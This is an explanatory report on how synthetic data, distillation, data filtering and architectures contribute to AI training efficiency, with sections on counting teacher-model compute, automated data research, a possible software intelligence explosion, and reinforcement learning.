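For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. In longer runs, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same validation loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rewritten text was no faster than training on web text, and training only on generated textbooks was worse.

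The comparison provides little evidence about the effects of a data shortage, because the web text was not repeated. The web text was also unfiltered, so filtering it with a good quality classifier might have produced some of the same gain. But Kang and colleagues measured loss on many kinds of human-written text, so their result depends less on the format of benchmark questions.

They also tested whether models trained on other models' output lose rare words and ideas, an effect known as model collapse. They did not find this effect with rewritten text, but saw signs of it with generated textbooks. Their experiments covered only one round of training on synthetic text, so they do not show what happens when each generation of models is trained on the previous generation's output.

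Synthetic training text from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave better results than text from a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter model brought no further improvement. If that holds more widely, developers can make useful synthetic text without running their largest models.

### Who pays for the teacher?

When a model is trained by distillation or on synthetic text, the usual compute count leaves out the compute used on the older model behind it. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate an earlier model, BERT. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of BERT's training compute. If only DistilBERT's compute is counted, the apparent gain is 100/3, or about 33 times. This is slightly too high, because BERT could have reached that level with less than its full training compute.

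If BERT's training counts too, the total is 103 percent of the compute needed to train BERT alone, and the multiplier falls to 0.97. The result changes again if one teacher trains many students, as the table shows for students that each need 3 percent of the teacher's compute.

| Students taught by one teacher | Multiplier without the teacher's compute | Multiplier with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 0.97 |
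| 10 | 33 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 33 | 25 |

Whether to count the compute used to train the teacher model depends on the question. A company that already has a strong model and wants a cheaper version can reasonably ignore it. So can a forecaster who wants to know how soon a smaller developer could match today's leading models, provided that the developer can get those models' output. The teacher's compute matters when forecasting the most capable models. Epoch AI notes that if developers have trained models with at most 10^25 FLOP, distillation lets them reach existing capabilities with less compute but does not let them reach higher ones with another 10^25 FLOP.

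Distillation can also look like steady progress even when the method stays the same. If the leading models improve every year, a student model of a fixed size can learn from a better teacher every year. Its performance rises while its own training compute stays the same, so a trend based on small models will show a continuing efficiency gain.

Generating the text also takes compute. A model uses about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, so rewriting a document at its original length takes about four per parameter for each new token. Kang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter generator for most of their experiments. For a 1-billion-parameter student trained on one-third rewritten text, generation would multiply the total compute by about 2.6 if no other model used the text. This would reduce a speedup of 5 to 10 times to 2 to 4 times, even without counting the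 generator's own training. For a 70-billion-parameter student, the same generator would add only about 2 percent. Generation therefore adds a larger share of compute in small experiments than it would for a developer training a large model.

### What the rival explanations imply for future progress

If better selection of web text produced most of the past gains, those gains may run out. Most of the datasets in the experiment with seven recipes and seven datasets came from the same Common Crawl archive, and there is a limit to how much filtering can improve a fixed archive. In that experiment, data and recipes together reduced the compute requirement by a factor of 1.57 a year, and recipes alone by 1.24. If the data gains stopped and the recipe gains continued, the requirement would halve about every 39 months instead of every 18.

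If architectures whose benefits grow with scale produced most of the gains, future progress depends on growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves show the transformer's multiplier over the LSTM rising by a factor of 1.7 when compute grows fourfold, by 1.3 when it doubles, and not at all when it stays constant. A shortage of text could also slow this kind of progress, because a fourfold increase in compute requires about twice as much text at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. Gundlach and colleagues measured the transformer's growing advantage on new text, so a developer who has to repeat text may get less of the benefit.

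Some savings from better use of text, such as Chinchilla's split between parameters and tokens, are not repeatable either.

A data shortage may take time to appear in measurements of progress. Most estimates measure how much compute a developer needs to match an earlier model, and there is already enough text to train that model. Better filters and distillation could keep reducing the compute needed to reach old levels of performance even while a lack of text holds back the leading models. If researchers instead compare methods on a fixed dataset, a shortage could make progress look faster, because compute multipliers are often larger when the amount of data is fixed.

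Automation could also speed up work on data. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has noted that many past improvements in pretraining data look like changes that automated researchers could test. An AI system could propose a filter, train small models with and without it, and keep the filter if the models trained with it score better. A thousand training runs at the smallest scale that Li and colleagues used take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a tiny fraction of the compute in a leading training run.

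Small tests favor strict filters because short runs do not exhaust the text that remains after filtering. Unless an automated researcher simulated the repetition that a large run would need, it might choose a filter that leaves too little text. Automated researchers that test filters faster would also sooner use up the gains from filtering. To keep progress going, they would have to find new sources of data or better ways to generate it.

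### A software-driven intelligence explosion

Forecasters care about the source of past gains partly because of a scenario called a software intelligence explosion. In this scenario, AI systems take over AI research and develop better software, which makes them better researchers, so progress accelerates without much more hardware.

Models of this scenario use a number r to measure the returns to software research. Doubling the total research effort to date multiplies training efficiency by 2^r, and progress can accelerate when r is above 1. Existing estimates of r are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson have pointed out that these estimates are based on the assumption that software becomes 3 times more efficient each year.

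In his Epoch AI post, Anson Ho writes that his best guess of a 10-fold efficiency gain per year should raise estimates of r several-fold and make an explosion seem much more likely. The increase may be smaller, because r depends on the logarithm of the efficiency gain. Replacing a 3-fold gain with a 10-fold one roughly doubles r if the estimate of past research effort stays the same. That would still raise an estimate of 0.6 above the threshold.

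But Ho also thinks these models overstate the effect of research effort. If past efficiency rose partly because training runs grew, automated researchers with a fixed amount of hardware could not repeat that part of the gain. Suppose half of a tenfold yearly gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from larger runs. Research would then account for a factor of about 3.2 a year, almost the same as the 3 in the existing models, and the two corrections would nearly cancel.

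A shortage of compute matters less if the gains came from data. Ho suggests that AI systems might be able to cause an explosion in software progress just by building better environments for reinforcement learning, although he does not know how far this could go. He now considers an explosion less likely than he did before studying the evidence, but he does not think a shortage of compute rules it out. He gives about a 15 percent chance to something like a 100,000-fold software improvement in one year.

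### Reinforcement learning is mostly missing from the estimates

Reinforcement learning has produced much of the recent improvement in AI systems. It does not depend on web text the way pretraining does, because the model learns from its own attempts at problems with checkable answers. A shortage of text could therefore slow pretraining while the finished systems continue to improve quickly. Developers would still need suitable problems, which is one reason they spend so much on training environments.

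The historical estimates show little about how fast post-training has improved. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study covers only pretraining, and later studies capture post-training only partly, because developers publish little about how much compute it uses. Epoch AI lists three estimates for post-training. Davidson and colleagues usually found gains of 5 to 30 times from individual techniques. Another analysis found that early reasoning models gained about 10 times on difficult science and mathematics questions. Anthropic has given an informal figure of 3 times a year without explaining it.

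None of these estimates separates better training problems from better learning algorithms. It is also unclear how much the gains depend on scale. Ho cites a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues in which improvements to reinforcement learning algorithms changed how fast performance rose with compute. A multiplier measured in a small reinforcement learning run may therefore be wrong for a large one, as it can be in pretraining.
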